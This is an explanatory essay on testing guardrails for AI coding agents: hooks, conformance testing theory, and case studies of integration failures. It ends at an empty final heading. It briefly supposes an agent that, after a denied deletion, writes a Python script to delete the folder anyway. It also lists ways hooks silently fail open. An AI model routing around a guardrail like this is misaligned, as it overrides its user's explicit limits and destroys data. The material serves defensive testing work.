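# Conformance tests and live end-to-end tests of AI agent guardrails

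## What has to happen for a guardrail to block an action?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works on a task by taking actions as well as writing text. A coding agent, for example, reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands on the user's computer. One wrong command can do lasting damage, such as deleting data or overwriting a customer database, so developers add guardrails. A guardrail is software outside the agent's own reasoning that is meant to stop, hold or alter a forbidden action.

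A developer can test a guardrail by sending it a sample request and checking that it returns the right answer in the right format. The developer can also try a forbidden action in the running system and check whether the action takes place. Sample requests are quicker to run and easier to repeat, but returning the right answer is only one of several things that have to happen for the guardrail to block an action.

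### Tool calls, hosts and hooks

A language model cannot delete a file by itself. According to Anthropic's guide *How tool use works*, the model only emits a structured request, known as a tool call, and other software runs the operation and returns the result. A tool call names a tool, such as the command line, and supplies the arguments, such as the command to run. The host is the program that runs the agent, calls the guardrail and carries out the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's Codex are both hosts.

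The host sends the model the conversation so far and a list of available tools, and the model returns one or more tool calls. The host executes them, adds the results to the conversation and sends everything back, repeating this loop until the model responds without a tool call. Tool calls take effect only when the host executes them, so the host is a natural place to attach a guardrail. Claude Code and Codex both provide hooks for this. A hook is a point where the host calls outside code, though the word often refers to that code as well. In both products, the hook that runs just before a tool call is called `PreToolUse`.

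Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy up a project in `/home/ana/shop`, and the model responds with the command `rm -rf /home/ana/archive`. On Linux and macOS, this command deletes the folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The folder is outside the project, and the user has set up a hook to deny such deletions.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

The user could also have written the rule in plain English, such as "never delete anything outside this project". It would go in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code loads at the start of every session. Anthropic describes these instructions as context for the model and does not guarantee strict compliance, especially where they are vague or contradict each other. Nothing except the model that proposes the deletion applies such a rule.

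Anthropic states that the host, not the model, enforces Claude Code's permission rules, which allow or deny particular tools and commands. Instructions in a prompt change what the model attempts, but the host still applies the same rules. Hooks are also enforced, as are sandboxes, which are limits that an operating system places on a program's access to files and the network. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe sandbox limits as boundaries that hold even when the agent is mistaken about what it is doing.

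A rule enforced in code can still depend on a language model's judgement. Claude Code, for example, lets users attach a hook that sends a proposed action to a second model, which decides whether to allow it. That decision may vary between runs, but the host enforces it either way. Enforcement in code therefore doesn't rely on the agent to comply, though it still depends on the code and on every step that connects the code to the action.

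### The six links

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives an example of a hook that denies destructive shell commands, and the user's hook is a variation on it. An entry in a settings file names the `PreToolUse` event, limits the hook to commands that begin with `rm` in the tool called Bash (the Linux and macOS command line), and gives the location of a short script. The script reads the proposed command and denies it if it would delete a folder outside the project. Six things have to go right for the hook to protect the archive, and a failure in any one of them can let the deletion through.

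The host first has to **load** the guardrail from its configuration. Claude Code looks for hooks in the user's personal settings, the project's settings, centrally managed organisation settings, and plugins, among other places, and the location determines where a hook applies. Cloud sessions do not read the personal settings file on the user's machine, so a hook defined only there runs in local sessions but not in cloud ones. An administrator can restrict a host to centrally managed hooks, and a single setting can switch hooks off. In an interactive session, Claude Code does not run hooks from settings files until the user accepts a trust dialog about the folder. OpenAI requires Codex users to review and trust command hooks before they run, unless the hooks are managed.

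The host then has to **call** the guardrail for this kind of action. Claude Code checks the tool's name against the hook's filter and the command against any further condition. On a Linux machine, the command to delete Ana's archive matches both, so the hook runs. On a Windows machine without Git Bash, Claude Code runs shell commands through a tool called PowerShell instead of the Bash tool, so a hook limited to Bash never fires. A small spelling difference in the filter can also keep a hook from firing. To cover every tool of an external server named `memory`, the filter has to be `mcp__memory__.*`, because `mcp__memory` matches no tool. Anthropic calls the filtering of individual commands best-effort and recommends permission rules over hooks for a hard prohibition.

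**Started.** Once called, the script and anything it relies on have to start. A mistyped file name, a missing execute permission or an absent interpreter is enough to prevent this. If a guardrail breaks, it either fails open, which lets the action run, or fails closed, which stops it. Command hooks in Claude Code generally fail open by default, so the host displays an error notice and executes the command anyway. The same happens when a hook exceeds its time limit, which is ten minutes for most command hooks. Since version 2.1.295, users can set `onFailure: "block"` to make the hook fail closed in both cases.

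Even `onFailure` does not cover every failure. The script in Anthropic's example uses the program `jq` to extract the command from the host's message, and Anthropic tells users to install it first. On a machine without `jq`, the script would get an empty command, find nothing to deny and exit normally. The host would treat this as a successful run that did not deny the action, so `onFailure` would not apply.

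Failures of this kind are hard to notice. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), compared designs that list what to permit with designs that list what to forbid. A mistake in a design that lists what to permit tends to refuse legitimate access, and users soon complain, while a mistake in one that lists what to forbid tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The deletion hook forbids specific actions, so if it stops working, the agent carries on with its ordinary tasks, and the user may see only an error notice, or nothing.

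**Decides to deny.** The script now has to reach the right decision. It receives a message in JSON, a common text format for structured data, which contains the following fields among others:

```json
{ "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_input": { "command": "rm -rf /home/ana/archive" } }
```

Anthropic's version denies any command that contains the text `rm -rf`, so the equivalent `rm -r -f` would pass. Ana's script also has to work out where the target is, which takes some care with relative paths such as `../archive`. If the script finds no reason to block the command, it ends without a reply. This does not approve the command, because the host still runs its normal permission checks, but those checks may be set to allow it.

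**Obeyed.** A decision to deny has no force until the host obeys it, and the host can only obey a reply that it recognises. The interface contract is the set of agreed inputs, outputs and error signals between a guardrail and its host. In Claude Code a script can deny a tool call by ending with exit code 2, a number that a program hands back when it finishes. It can also end with code 0 and print a reply such as this one:

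```json
{ "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "deny",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "Target lies outside the project" } }
```

In Claude Code, a hook that exits with code 1 and prints no valid JSON does not block anything by default, even though exit code 1 conventionally signals failure on Unix systems. A script that puts `permissionDecision` at the top level of its reply still produces valid JSON, but Anthropic notes that the host ignores the misplaced field without reporting an error. A hook that runs in the background cannot block an action because the host does not wait for its reply.

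In one documented case, a command can run after a guardrail correctly denies it, even though the guardrail and the host both behave as specified. Claude Code supports extensions called mods, which run inside the host's own process and can return a decision after the hooks have finished. If the machine has no centrally managed settings and no team or enterprise login is in use, a mod can approve a call that a hook has blocked.

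**The effect does not occur.** The archive must still exist at the end of the chain. Cancelling one tool call does not guarantee this, because the host passes the reason for the denial back to the model so that it can adjust, and the model may then try another way to delete the folder. For example, it could write and run a short Python program that does so. The hook's filter would skip the new command because it begins with `python`.

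### Paths and complete mediation

A path is a route by which an action can reach its effect. The shell tool is one path to Ana's archive, and others may run through a file-editing tool, a sub-agent (a second agent that the first one starts) or a remote tool server. A University of Vermont guide to Claude Code points out that the built-in file tools and the shell can reach the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. Anthropic says that permission rules for files cover the built-in file tools and the shell commands that the host recognises, but not a Python or Node script that opens files itself. It recommends the operating system's sandbox for that case.

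In Claude Code, hooks from settings files also run when a sub-agent calls a tool, so Ana's hook would apply there too. A hook defined for a particular sub-agent runs only while that sub-agent is active. Some tool calls bypass the user's hooks because of where they run. Developers who build their own host on Anthropic's models can switch on tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search and code execution. These tools have usually finished by the time their results reach the developer's host, so the host's own guardrail has no chance to intervene.

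Complete mediation means that every relevant action passes through the guardrail, whatever path it takes. Saltzer and Schroeder stated it as a design principle for protection systems: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied it to startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. For an agent, that would include a session that begins before its guardrail has loaded. Complete mediation depends on the whole system, so examining the guardrail's script alone cannot establish it.

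### Which links each test reaches

A conformance test checks that a component behaves as its interface contract or specification requires, usually in isolation. Ana can test her hook this way with one line at the command prompt. She feeds the script a sample JSON message about `rm -rf /home/ana/archive` and inspects the reply and the exit code. Anthropic suggests the same procedure for scripts that produce errors. The sample message is a test double, which is a mock, stub or simulation that replaces a real component during a test. Here it replaces the host. The test checks the decision to deny and the format of the reply, but not whether the host loads, calls and starts the hook, because Ana has done all three by hand, in her own command line and with her own programs installed.

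A tester can also run a conformance test on the host by replacing the guardrail with a stub that denies everything and checking that the host cancels the tool call. A pass shows that the host obeys well-formed denials. The host may also have loaded and started the stub correctly, but it would have done so using the stub's configuration, not Ana's. If the guardrail and the host both pass, the tests cover the fourth and fifth links for the cases in the samples and leave the other four unverified.

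A live end-to-end test sends a forbidden but harmless action through the running system and checks whether its effect occurs. Ana could create a folder outside the project with one worthless file in it, have the agent try to delete the folder, and then check whether the file is still there. Anthropic's documentation contains similar tests. In one, the user asks Claude to add a comment to a protected file. In another, the user checks that a hook fails closed by setting `onFailure` to `"block"`, deliberately leaving the script missing, and asking Claude to run the harmless command `ls`. The host should refuse to run it.

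| Link | Conformance test of the guardrail | Conformance test of the host | Live end-to-end test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The host loads the guardrail | No | No | Yes |
| 2. The host calls it for this action | No | No | Yes |
| 3. The guardrail starts successfully | No, the tester starts it | No, a stub runs instead | Yes |
| 4. The guardrail decides to deny | Yes, for the sample requests | No, the stub has a fixed answer | Yes, for the attempted action |
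| 5. The host obeys | Only the format of the reply | Yes, for well-formed replies | Yes |
| 6. The effect does not occur | No | No | Yes, on the path tested |

A surviving file is evidence about the guardrail only if the test created a demand, meaning an occasion on which the guardrail should block. The file also survives if the model never proposes the deletion or the user refuses it at a permission prompt, and in either case the hook may have contributed nothing. Claude Code's debug log can show whether the hook ran and how it ended, which helps tell these cases apart.

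The result also applies only to the path and configuration tested. If the hook stops the deletion through the Bash tool on Ana's Linux laptop, with her personal settings file in place, all six links worked that time. A colleague on Windows, a cloud session that never reads Ana's settings, and a Python program that deletes the same folder each involve a different chain, so each needs its own test.

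## What does passing a conformance test prove?

Conformance testing took its standard form in telecommunications, where equipment from competing manufacturers has to work together. ISO/IEC 9646, whose first part the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) publishes as Recommendation X.290, is an international standard for testing whether a product follows a communication protocol. Conformance testing is meant to make it more probable that different implementations can work together (ITU, 1995). Conformance is necessary for this but not sufficient, because two products can follow the same protocol and still fail to work together fully. ITU therefore recommends trial interworking as well, in which engineers connect the real products and see whether they communicate.

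Most protocols are too complex to test exhaustively, so a product can pass a conformance test and still contain errors. Conformance tests also do not cover performance, robustness or reliability, so a product that crashes occasionally could pass.

Protocols also leave some choices open, such as the length of an inactivity timer, and two suppliers may choose differently. The same could happen with a host and a guardrail. If the interface contract sets no time limit, a host that waits five seconds for an answer and a guardrail that takes eight seconds to decide both conform, but the guardrail's denial will always arrive too late.

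In ITU's framework, passing a test is evidence that the product meets the requirement that the test targets. Passing the full set gives confidence that the product has the required capabilities and behaves correctly in representative exchanges. For Ana's deletion hook, this would mean that the script returns a well-formed denial for typical forbidden commands.

### Contracts written by the consumer

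Many programs exchange messages without a published protocol to conform to. In *Consumer-Driven Contracts* (2006), Ian Robinson proposed that the requirements for a service (the provider) should come from the programs that use it (the consumers). The contract consists of the parts of the provider's messages that each consumer relies on, and the provider can change anything else.

Martin Fowler's *ContractTest* (2011) describes a related practice. A team usually tests its own code against a test double of an outside service, and the double can become outdated when the service changes. Fowler recommends periodically running a separate set of tests that make the same calls to the real service and check that the double still matches it.

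Pact, an open-source testing tool, combines the two ideas. In Pact's terms, the host is the consumer, because it sends the request, and the guardrail is the provider. The host's developers write a test in which their code sends a request for a forbidden deletion to a mock guardrail that Pact supplies, and receives "deny". Pact records the request and the expected reply in a file. The guardrail's developers then use Pact to replay the request to the real guardrail and compare its reply with the recorded one.

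This procedure connects the two sides better than two unrelated test suites would, because the real guardrail has to return the reply that the host's tests depend on. Pact's documentation says that contract tests do not check side effects. In its example of a service that accepts orders, a contract test checks that both sides agree on the request and the response, while a functional test checks that the service stored the order. Likewise, a contract test of the guardrail does not check whether the folder still exists.

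The recorded file also contains only the exchanges that the consumer's developers thought of. If they wrote tests for "allow" and "deny" but none for a guardrail that crashes, the contract does not cover a crash.

### A formal definition of conformance

Testing theory can show exactly when such an omission matters. The best-developed theory for this purpose is Jan Tretmans's input/output conformance (ioco), which models a component as a set of states connected by labelled steps. A step can be an input (marked ?), an output (marked !), or an internal action that a tester cannot see. A tester can also observe that a component is waiting and will produce no output, written δ.

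An implementation conforms to a specification if, after every sequence of events that the specification describes, each output it can produce is one that the specification allows at that point. Silence counts as an output here. In symbols, with *i* for the implementation and *s* for the specification:

```
i ioco s   ⇔   for every σ in Straces(s):
               out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ)
```

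*Straces(s)* is the set of event sequences, or traces, that the specification describes, including observed silences. The set *out(i after σ)* contains everything the implementation might produce next after the trace σ. The symbol ⊆ means that the first set contains nothing outside the second, so an implementation may omit some allowed outputs but may not add any.

The definition covers only traces that appear in the specification. The implementation must accept every input at any time, but if the specification does not mention an input in some state, no trace continues with it, and the implementation may respond in any way. Noroozi, Mousavi and Willemse (2013), in *Decomposability in Input Output Conformance Testing*, point out that this freedom lets testers work with partial specifications, which are common in practice.

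### When two conforming parts form a non-conforming whole

*Compositional Testing with IOCO* (van der Bijl, Rensink and Tretmans, 2003) shows that components can each conform to their own specifications and still form a system that does not conform to the combined specification. Its smallest counter-example has a sender and a receiver. The sender's specification allows it to send a signal *x* twice and then send nothing more. The receiver's specification has it accept *x* once. The actual sender sends *x* twice, and the actual receiver accepts *x* as often as it arrives. Both conform, because no trace in the receiver's specification contains a second *x*.

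When the specifications run side by side, written *s₁‖s₂*, a shared signal can occur only if both sides have a step for it. The receiver's specification has no step for a second *x*, so after the first one the combined specification allows only silence. The real pair sends *x* again:

```
out(i₁‖i₂ after !x) = {!x}
out(s₁‖s₂ after !x) = {δ}
```

The first set is not contained in the second, so the whole does not conform. This happens because an input missing from a specification has two meanings. When a tester checks the receiver alone, it means that any response is acceptable, but when the specifications are combined, it means that the event cannot happen.

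Van der Bijl and colleagues give the more realistic example of a coffee machine with one part that handles money and another that makes drinks. After a one-euro coin, the money part orders coffee. The drink part may then pour coffee or send an error signal, which the money part's specification leaves out. The money part as built returns one euro when it receives an error. This is a sensible addition, and the specification permits it. Each part conforms to its own specification, but the assembled machine can produce an error where the combined specification allows only coffee.

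They then prove that the problem disappears if both specifications cover every input in every state:

```
i₁ ioco s₁  and  i₂ ioco s₂   ⇒   i₁‖i₂ ioco s₁‖s₂
```

A second theorem extends the result to systems whose internal messages an outside observer cannot see. Under these conditions, engineers who have shown that each part conforms do not need to test the assembled system for conformance.

For specifications with gaps, the same paper offers a mechanical repair called demonic completion. For each missing input, it adds a step to a state that explicitly allows any behaviour, and the theorem then applies. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Specifications for ioco Testing*, object that the repair can conceal a poor specification. In their vending machine example, a machine could tell the customer that the drink is ready without having served one and still conform to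 the completed specification.

### A guardrail that answers with an error

The same gap can let a forbidden action through. Suppose the host's specification says that on receiving a tool call, the host asks the guardrail, runs the call if the answer is "allow" and cancels it if the answer is "deny". The guardrail's specification says that for a forbidden call it answers "deny", or "error" if it cannot reach a decision:

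```
Host:       ?call  !ask   then   ?allow !run   or   ?deny !cancel
Guardrail:  ?ask   then   !deny   or   !error     (forbidden call)
```

The host has to do something when it receives "error", and its developers made it run the call. The host still conforms, because no trace in its specification contains "error". The guardrail also conforms, because "error" is one of its allowed outputs. If a forbidden command arrives while the guardrail's rule database is unavailable, the guardrail returns "error" and the host runs the command. The combined specification allows only `!cancel` as the externally visible output after this call, but the real system can produce either `!cancel` or `!run`.

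To use the theorem, the developers have to add "error" to the host's specification. The protection they get depends on what they write there.

| What the host's specification says about "error" | Does a host that runs the call conform? | What follows if both parts conform |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | The theorem does not apply |
| Any response is allowed | Yes | The system conforms, and the forbidden call may run |
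| The host runs the call | Yes | The system conforms, and the forbidden call runs after an error |
| The host cancels the call | No | The host cancels the forbidden call after an error |

The dangerous host fails its own conformance test only under the last version. Claude Code's default resembles the third version, since Anthropic documents that the action goes ahead when a command hook crashes. A user who keeps that default can therefore have a conforming host and a hook that conforms whenever it runs, but no protection when the hook crashes.

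"Every input" also includes a malformed reply from the guardrail, two contradictory replies, or a denial that arrives after the host has stopped waiting. The host's specification must define what the host does with each of these in every state where it could arrive.

### What the theorem still assumes

The theorem assumes that the components conform, which a finite set of passed tests cannot establish. Ioco covers every trace in the specification, and there may be infinitely many. Noroozi and colleagues explain that the theory has a method for generating tests that never fail a conforming implementation, and that for every departure from the specification, some test could in theory detect it. Testers still have to generate and run that test, and if the component's behaviour varies, the fault has to appear during the run. The theory also assumes that the real component behaves like some model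 of the required kind, which van der Bijl and colleagues call the test hypothesis.

The model also assumes that the host and the guardrail are connected, and that the host receives "deny" in the same step in which the guardrail outputs it. In a real system, the script returns a denial as text or an exit code, which the host has to collect and interpret. If the host never loads the hook, or calls it only for a tool that the agent does not use, the running system is no longer the pair *i₁‖i₂* that the theorem describes. The proof therefore does not cover the first three of the six links (loading, calling and starting the guardrail) unless someone adds them to the model. The same is true of other ways to produce the same effect, such as a Python program that deletes the folder.

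Finally, the theorem shows only that the system conforms to the combined specifications of its parts, which need not forbid the deletion of Ana's archive. Noroozi and colleagues instead start from a specification of the whole system and a known platform, and derive what the missing component must do for the whole system to be correct. For a guardrail, the specification would be a requirement such as "no tool call deletes a folder outside the project", and the platform would be the host. This derivation is not always possible. For example, if the host runs a tool call even after the guardrail fails with an error, no guardrail that sometimes fails this way can meet the requirement.

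Better test doubles can close part of the gap. In *Compositional ioco using model-based mocking*, Booy, Keiren and van der Bijl generate a mock of one component from its specification and connect the real component under test to it. They prove that the mock can stand in for the real partner if the partner conforms to its specification, neither component ever sends the other a message it cannot accept, and the partner's specification covers the inputs it receives from elsewhere. Their tool checks for unexpected messages to the mock while the test runs. A mock generated this way from the guardrail's specification could return "error" as well as "deny", so it could expose the dangerous host, which a hand-written stub that always denies would miss.

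Booy and colleagues tried the method on an open-source web shop made of separate services. They put one deliberate fault in each of 20 copies of its shopping-basket service. Tests that mocked the other services exposed 19 of the faults, as did tests that ran all the real services together. The remaining fault was probably in code that never runs. Mocking was significantly faster for six of the 19 and never significantly slower. The experiment shows little about failures between services, because only one of the faults required an exchange with another service to detect, and none was in how the services were connected.

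### What agent-protocol suites check

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which agents use external tool servers. Its official conformance suite, described in Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework*, tests clients and servers separately. To test a client, the part of the host that communicates with tool servers, the suite starts a test server, runs the client against it and records the messages. To test a server, the suite acts as a client, sends requests and checks the responses.

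Carleton (2026), a Model Context Protocol maintainer at Anthropic, describes the specification released on 28 July 2026 as the first to require conformance tests. A change to observable protocol behaviour now becomes final only once the conformance suite contains a test scenario for it. A file accompanying the scenario lists every "must" and "should" in the proposal, each with either a check or a reason for leaving it out. Observable behaviour means what the other side of a connection can detect, such as messages, HTTP status codes and, for local programs, exit codes. A folder disappearing from a disk does not count unless a message reveals it.

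The listed reasons for leaving requirements out show where the suite stops. mcpkit's *Conformance Coverage*, a page from an independent implementation of the protocol, reproduces them for twelve proposals. Added up, they contain 79 requirements with a check, 78 excluded ones and two that still lack a check. Many of the exclusions are obsolete or concern matters such as caching, but a few bear directly on guardrails:

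- A server should stop work on a cancelled request as soon as practical. The suite does not check this, because it cannot observe the server's work from outside.
- Server developers must apply appropriate access controls. The stated reason for the exclusion is that protocol messages cannot test this.
- Programs that relay messages between clients and servers have requirements of their own, which the suite does not test. A guardrail built as a gateway in front of a tool server is such a program.

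Some of the 79 checks involve refusals. For example, a server must reject requests with invalid headers or tampered saved state. Because the suite works from the server's messages, a server could carry out such a request, return the required error, and still pass. None of the checks listed for these proposals establishes that a refused call had no effect.

The tower-mcp project reports that its software library for the protocol passes all 39 server checks and 264 of 266 client checks for the November 2025 specification. This is good evidence that programs built with the library can exchange messages with other programs, but not that a guardrail works, because the test suite doesn't install or attack one.

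The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which agents use to pass tasks to one another, has a compatibility kit that tests implementations against the specification. A separate A2A integration kit runs agents built with different software libraries together and records which combinations work. This is close to the trial interworking that the ITU recommended, though it still tests communication between cooperating agents.

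ANIP, a smaller protocol, comes closer to checking effects. Its *Conformance and Contract Testing* separates 44 tests of protocol behaviour from a second set, called contract tests, that check whether a service acts as it declares. One contract test calls an operation the service declares read-only, then looks for changes in the service's audit log and, where possible, its storage. A pass based on both earns a higher confidence level than a pass based on the log alone. Unlike Pact's contract tests, ANIP's examine side effects. They do not test refusals, but the same storage check after a denied request would show whether the denial had prevented the change.

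### The dispute over integrated tests

Even if separate passes prove little about the whole system, some experienced developers have argued against relying on tests of the whole. J. B. Rainsberger, a software consultant, made the best-known case in *Integrated Tests Are a Scam*, a series of articles that began in 2009. He defined an integrated test as one whose result depends on more than one non-trivial piece of behaviour being correct. Each added part multiplies the number of such tests needed for thorough coverage. A guardrail with 20 rules, a host with five ways of handling a reply and four tools would have 400 combinations, compared with 29 cases if testers could examine each part alone.

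As an alternative, Rainsberger proposes testing each part against doubles and matching every assumption in a double with a contract test of the real part. If a stub guardrail returns "deny" in the host's tests, some test of the real guardrail has to show that it can return "deny" in the same situation. This method informally resembles the composition theorem and needs similar conditions, such as including "error" as a possible answer in the tests. Rainsberger limits his claim to what he calls basic correctness, meaning that the program computes the right answer on technology that works perfectly. The claim doesn't cover failures such as a missing interpreter or an expired time limit.

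In *Just Say No to More End-to-End Tests*, published on Google's testing blog in 2015, Mike Wacker argued against relying heavily on end-to-end tests because they are slow, they often fail for reasons unrelated to the code, and a failure does not show which part is at fault. Reliability is an even bigger problem when testing agents, because the model may respond differently on each run and may never propose the forbidden action. Wacker still suggested a mix of about 70% unit tests, 20% integration tests of a few parts together and 10% end-to-end tests, and he acknowledged that units that work in isolation may not work together.

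Kent C. Dodds, a developer and teacher, took the other side in *Write tests. Not too many. Mostly integration.* (2017), arguing that integration tests offer the best balance between confidence and effort, and that replacing a part with a mock removes all confidence in the connection to that part. For a guardrail, that connection includes loading and calling the hook.

Van der Bijl and colleagues show that if the specifications are complete and the surrounding system has no faults, a failure seen through that system indicates a real fault in the component. A pass does not prove the component correct, because the surrounding system can hide its faults. For example, a live test of Ana's hook could pass because a permission rule stopped the deletion, even if her script would have allowed it. Live tests therefore cannot replace tests of the script itself.

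Daca and colleagues' method identifies where integration tests are needed. It combines the specifications of two parts and removes every input after which one part might send something the other's specification does not cover. For the remaining inputs, the whole conforms if the parts do, so no integration tests are needed. The removed inputs need a stronger specification, more observable outputs or an integration test.

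In the example where the host's specification omits "error", the method would remove every tool call on which the guardrail might fail, because the user can't prevent that failure. If the guardrail can fail on any call, separate tests are not enough for any call. Adding "cancel after an error" to the host's specification would restore those calls, but only within the modelled wiring, so live tests would still have to check the real connection.

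## How often do parts that meet their specifications fail together?

The composition theorem explains how two parts that each meet their specifications can fail together, but not how often they do. Researchers have studied such failures in ordinary software for decades, and their findings suggest what to expect when a guardrail runs in a real host.

### A rocket tested with a simulated part

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 30 seconds after lift-off, broke up and exploded. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement for the main computer. Its design was almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The part of its software that aligned the unit before launch kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, though it no longer served any purpose.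 Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and a value related to that speed became too large for the 16-bit number in which the software tried to store it.

The active unit and its identical backup both shut down for this reason, less than a tenth of a second apart. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

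The Board found that the supplier was "only following the specification given to it", which required the processor to stop after any detected exception. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification. The Board still considered the unprotected number conversion a design error, so integration was not the only problem, but engineers testing against that specification had no reason to look for the error.

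Engineers had tested the unit rigorously on its own, though never with Ariane 5's flight path. They had also run many closed-loop simulations of complete flights, in which the main computer's commands affect the readings it receives next. Much of the equipment in these simulations was real, but specially written software replaced the two inertial units. The real unit was included only in some simpler tests, which the Board understood to cover electrical connections and low-level communication. These simpler tests resembled a conformance test of a guardrail's reply format.

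The project had originally planned to include the real units and feed them artificial signals. It dropped the plan in 1992 for four reasons:

- The units already counted as fully qualified on their own.
- The artificial signals were too imprecise to demonstrate the accuracy of the navigation software.
- Engineers could simulate the unit's failures only with a model, not with real equipment.
- The unit worked in cycles of one millisecond and the simulation in cycles of six, which complicated the connection.

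The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but objected that a system test also has to verify the whole system for its particular use. Neither qualifying the units separately nor flying them earlier on Ariane 4 could, in its view, replace that verification. It concluded that engineers could have detected the failure if they had included the real units in the tests, and it recommended closed-loop tests with as much real equipment as technically feasible.

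### Failures between cloud systems

One accident is little evidence of how often such failures happen. Cloud computing offers more cases because its services consist of many separately developed systems. In *Fail through the Cracks*, Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) studied what they call cross-system interaction failures, which are caused by a discrepancy between two systems even though neither has a bug according to its own specification.

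They first examined 55 public incident reports, including 20 recent reports from Google Cloud, 20 from Microsoft Azure, and all 15 incident summaries that Amazon Web Services had published. They attributed 11 of the incidents (20%) to interactions between systems. Those 11 lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight also disrupted other services.

In one case, a deregistered monitor reported that the system handling Google's user IDs was using zero resources. A quota system treated zero as the expected load and cut that system's resources, which caused an outage that affected YouTube and Gmail. A check of the message format would have missed the error because zero is a well-formed number.

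Public incident reports contain few technical details, and the researchers had to use their judgement to classify them, so they also studied seven open-source systems that companies often run together. They searched the systems' issue trackers for serious, resolved problems from real use whose title or summary named at least two of the seven. They drew a random sample of 360 from the 1,428 matches, and two team members independently classified each one. The sample contained 120 cross-system interaction failures.

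One of these involved Spark, which processes large datasets, and HDFS, which stores files across many machines. HDFS reports the size of a compressed file as −1. Spark's code required every file size to be zero or more, so any job that read a compressed file failed. HDFS was following its own convention, and Spark was applying a sensible rule about file sizes. The developers fixed the problem by changing one condition in Spark:

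```
Before:   length >= 0
After:    length >= -1
```

The value −1 corresponds to the guardrail's "error" reply in the previous section. Testing with an HDFS stub that always returned ordinary file sizes would not have revealed the problem. The fix works only for Spark, and Tang and colleagues warn that other programs reading the same field may still fail.

Timing can cause the same kind of mismatch. Flink, another data-processing system, runs its jobs in containers, which are units of computing capacity that it requests from the resource manager YARN. It repeated its request every 500 milliseconds. When YARN took longer than that to respond, Flink requested all the outstanding containers again along with the new ones. The requests grew into the thousands and overloaded YARN. Flink's developers first made the interval adjustable, and about six months later they rewrote the code so that it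 no longer depended on a quick response.

### Settings that get lost between systems

Tang and colleagues sorted the 120 failures by kind of interaction. Of these, 61 (51%) were in the data plane, which covers reading and writing files, tables and streams. Another 39 (32%) were in the management plane, which covers configuration and monitoring, and 20 (17%) were in the control plane, which covers tasks such as scheduling and allocating resources.

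The management plane matters most for guardrails, because a configuration entry usually connects a guardrail to its host. Configuration caused 30 of the 39 management failures. In 18 of those 30, one system silently ignored a setting or unexpectedly overrode it, often while converting it or merging it with other settings. For example, Spark's client for the database system Hive ignored the settings for Kerberos, a system for verifying identities, and in another case Hive ignored every update to Spark's configuration. A hook that disappears when settings are merged breaks the first of the six links.

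The other nine management failures concerned monitoring. In one, Spark reported success for YARN jobs that had failed. A status message from the host is therefore weaker evidence than a direct check of the effect.

Existing tests rarely covered these connections. Only 6% of Spark's integration tests involved another system, and each used one fixed version of it, which might differ from the version in use. Of the 115 failures with a merged fix, developers repaired 68 in modules dedicated to connecting one system to another. These modules make up less than 5% of the code, so they are a good place to begin testing.

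### Testing Spark and Hive together

Tang and colleagues tested Spark and Hive together to find out whether problems like those in past failure reports remained. They chose this pair because it had the most failures in their collection, so the result doesn't represent software in general.

Their tool wrote 422 values, 210 valid and 212 invalid, through one of three interfaces and read them back through the same interface or another one. It repeated this with three storage formats. Valid values had to come back unchanged, and the systems had to reject invalid values or correct them with a message. The behaviour also had to be consistent across interfaces and formats.

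These simple checks exposed 15 discrepancies. The researchers reported 13 of them, and developers acknowledged nine, confirming two as bugs. For the rest, developers replied that users could avoid the problem by changing settings. But Spark's SQL interface alone has more than 350 settings, and the researchers considered it daunting to get consistent behaviour by adjusting them.

Seven of the discrepancies concerned errors. When the tool wrote a decimal number with too many digits through Spark's SQL interface, Spark rejected it with an error, but when the tool used Spark's DataFrame interface, the same number became an empty value. An AI agent's host could have a similar inconsistency if one path refused a forbidden request and another accepted an altered version of it. A test of only the first path would miss the inconsistency.

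### Errors that the software reports and then mishandles

When a guardrail crashes or reports an error, it depends on the host to respond safely. Research on large data systems suggests that the host's error-handling code deserves particular suspicion. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used distributed systems. They examined the reports, logs, code and repairs, and reproduced 73 of the failures by hand.

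They classed 48 of the failures as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system. In 44 of these (92%), the software had explicitly signalled a non-fatal error, and the code that handled it made things worse. The same was true of 25% of the other failures. These error-handling failures were mostly ordinary bugs within one system, unlike the mismatches that Tang and colleagues studied, but they arose at the same kind of point, where one piece of code reports a problem and another has to act on it.

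Developers had almost always foreseen that the error could occur but had paid little attention to what should happen next. In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the error handler was empty or only logged a message. In one case, a developer had left the comment "TODO" where the recovery code should have been, and the failure brought down a production cluster of 4,000 machines. By default, Claude Code also reports a crashed hook without acting on the error, although this is a documented choice.

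Yuan and colleagues estimated that basic testing of the error-handling code could have detected the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. For 35%, a tool or a reviewer could have recognised the mistake without knowing how the system worked. The researchers built such a tool, Aspirator, and ran it on nine systems. It found 121 new bugs and 379 questionable practices, and raised 115 false alarms. Developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the 171 problems that the researchers reported.

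The study also found that a unit test could reproduce 77% of all 198 failures. This seems to give some support to testing parts separately, though the researchers already knew which failure they wanted to reproduce, and some of the tests covered more than one part. For a data-loss failure in the database HBase, for example, the test started three processes that acted as a small cluster. A conformance suite for a guardrail can apply the finding by including crashes, timeouts and error replies, but the host's response to each also needs a test.

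### Two versions that no longer agree

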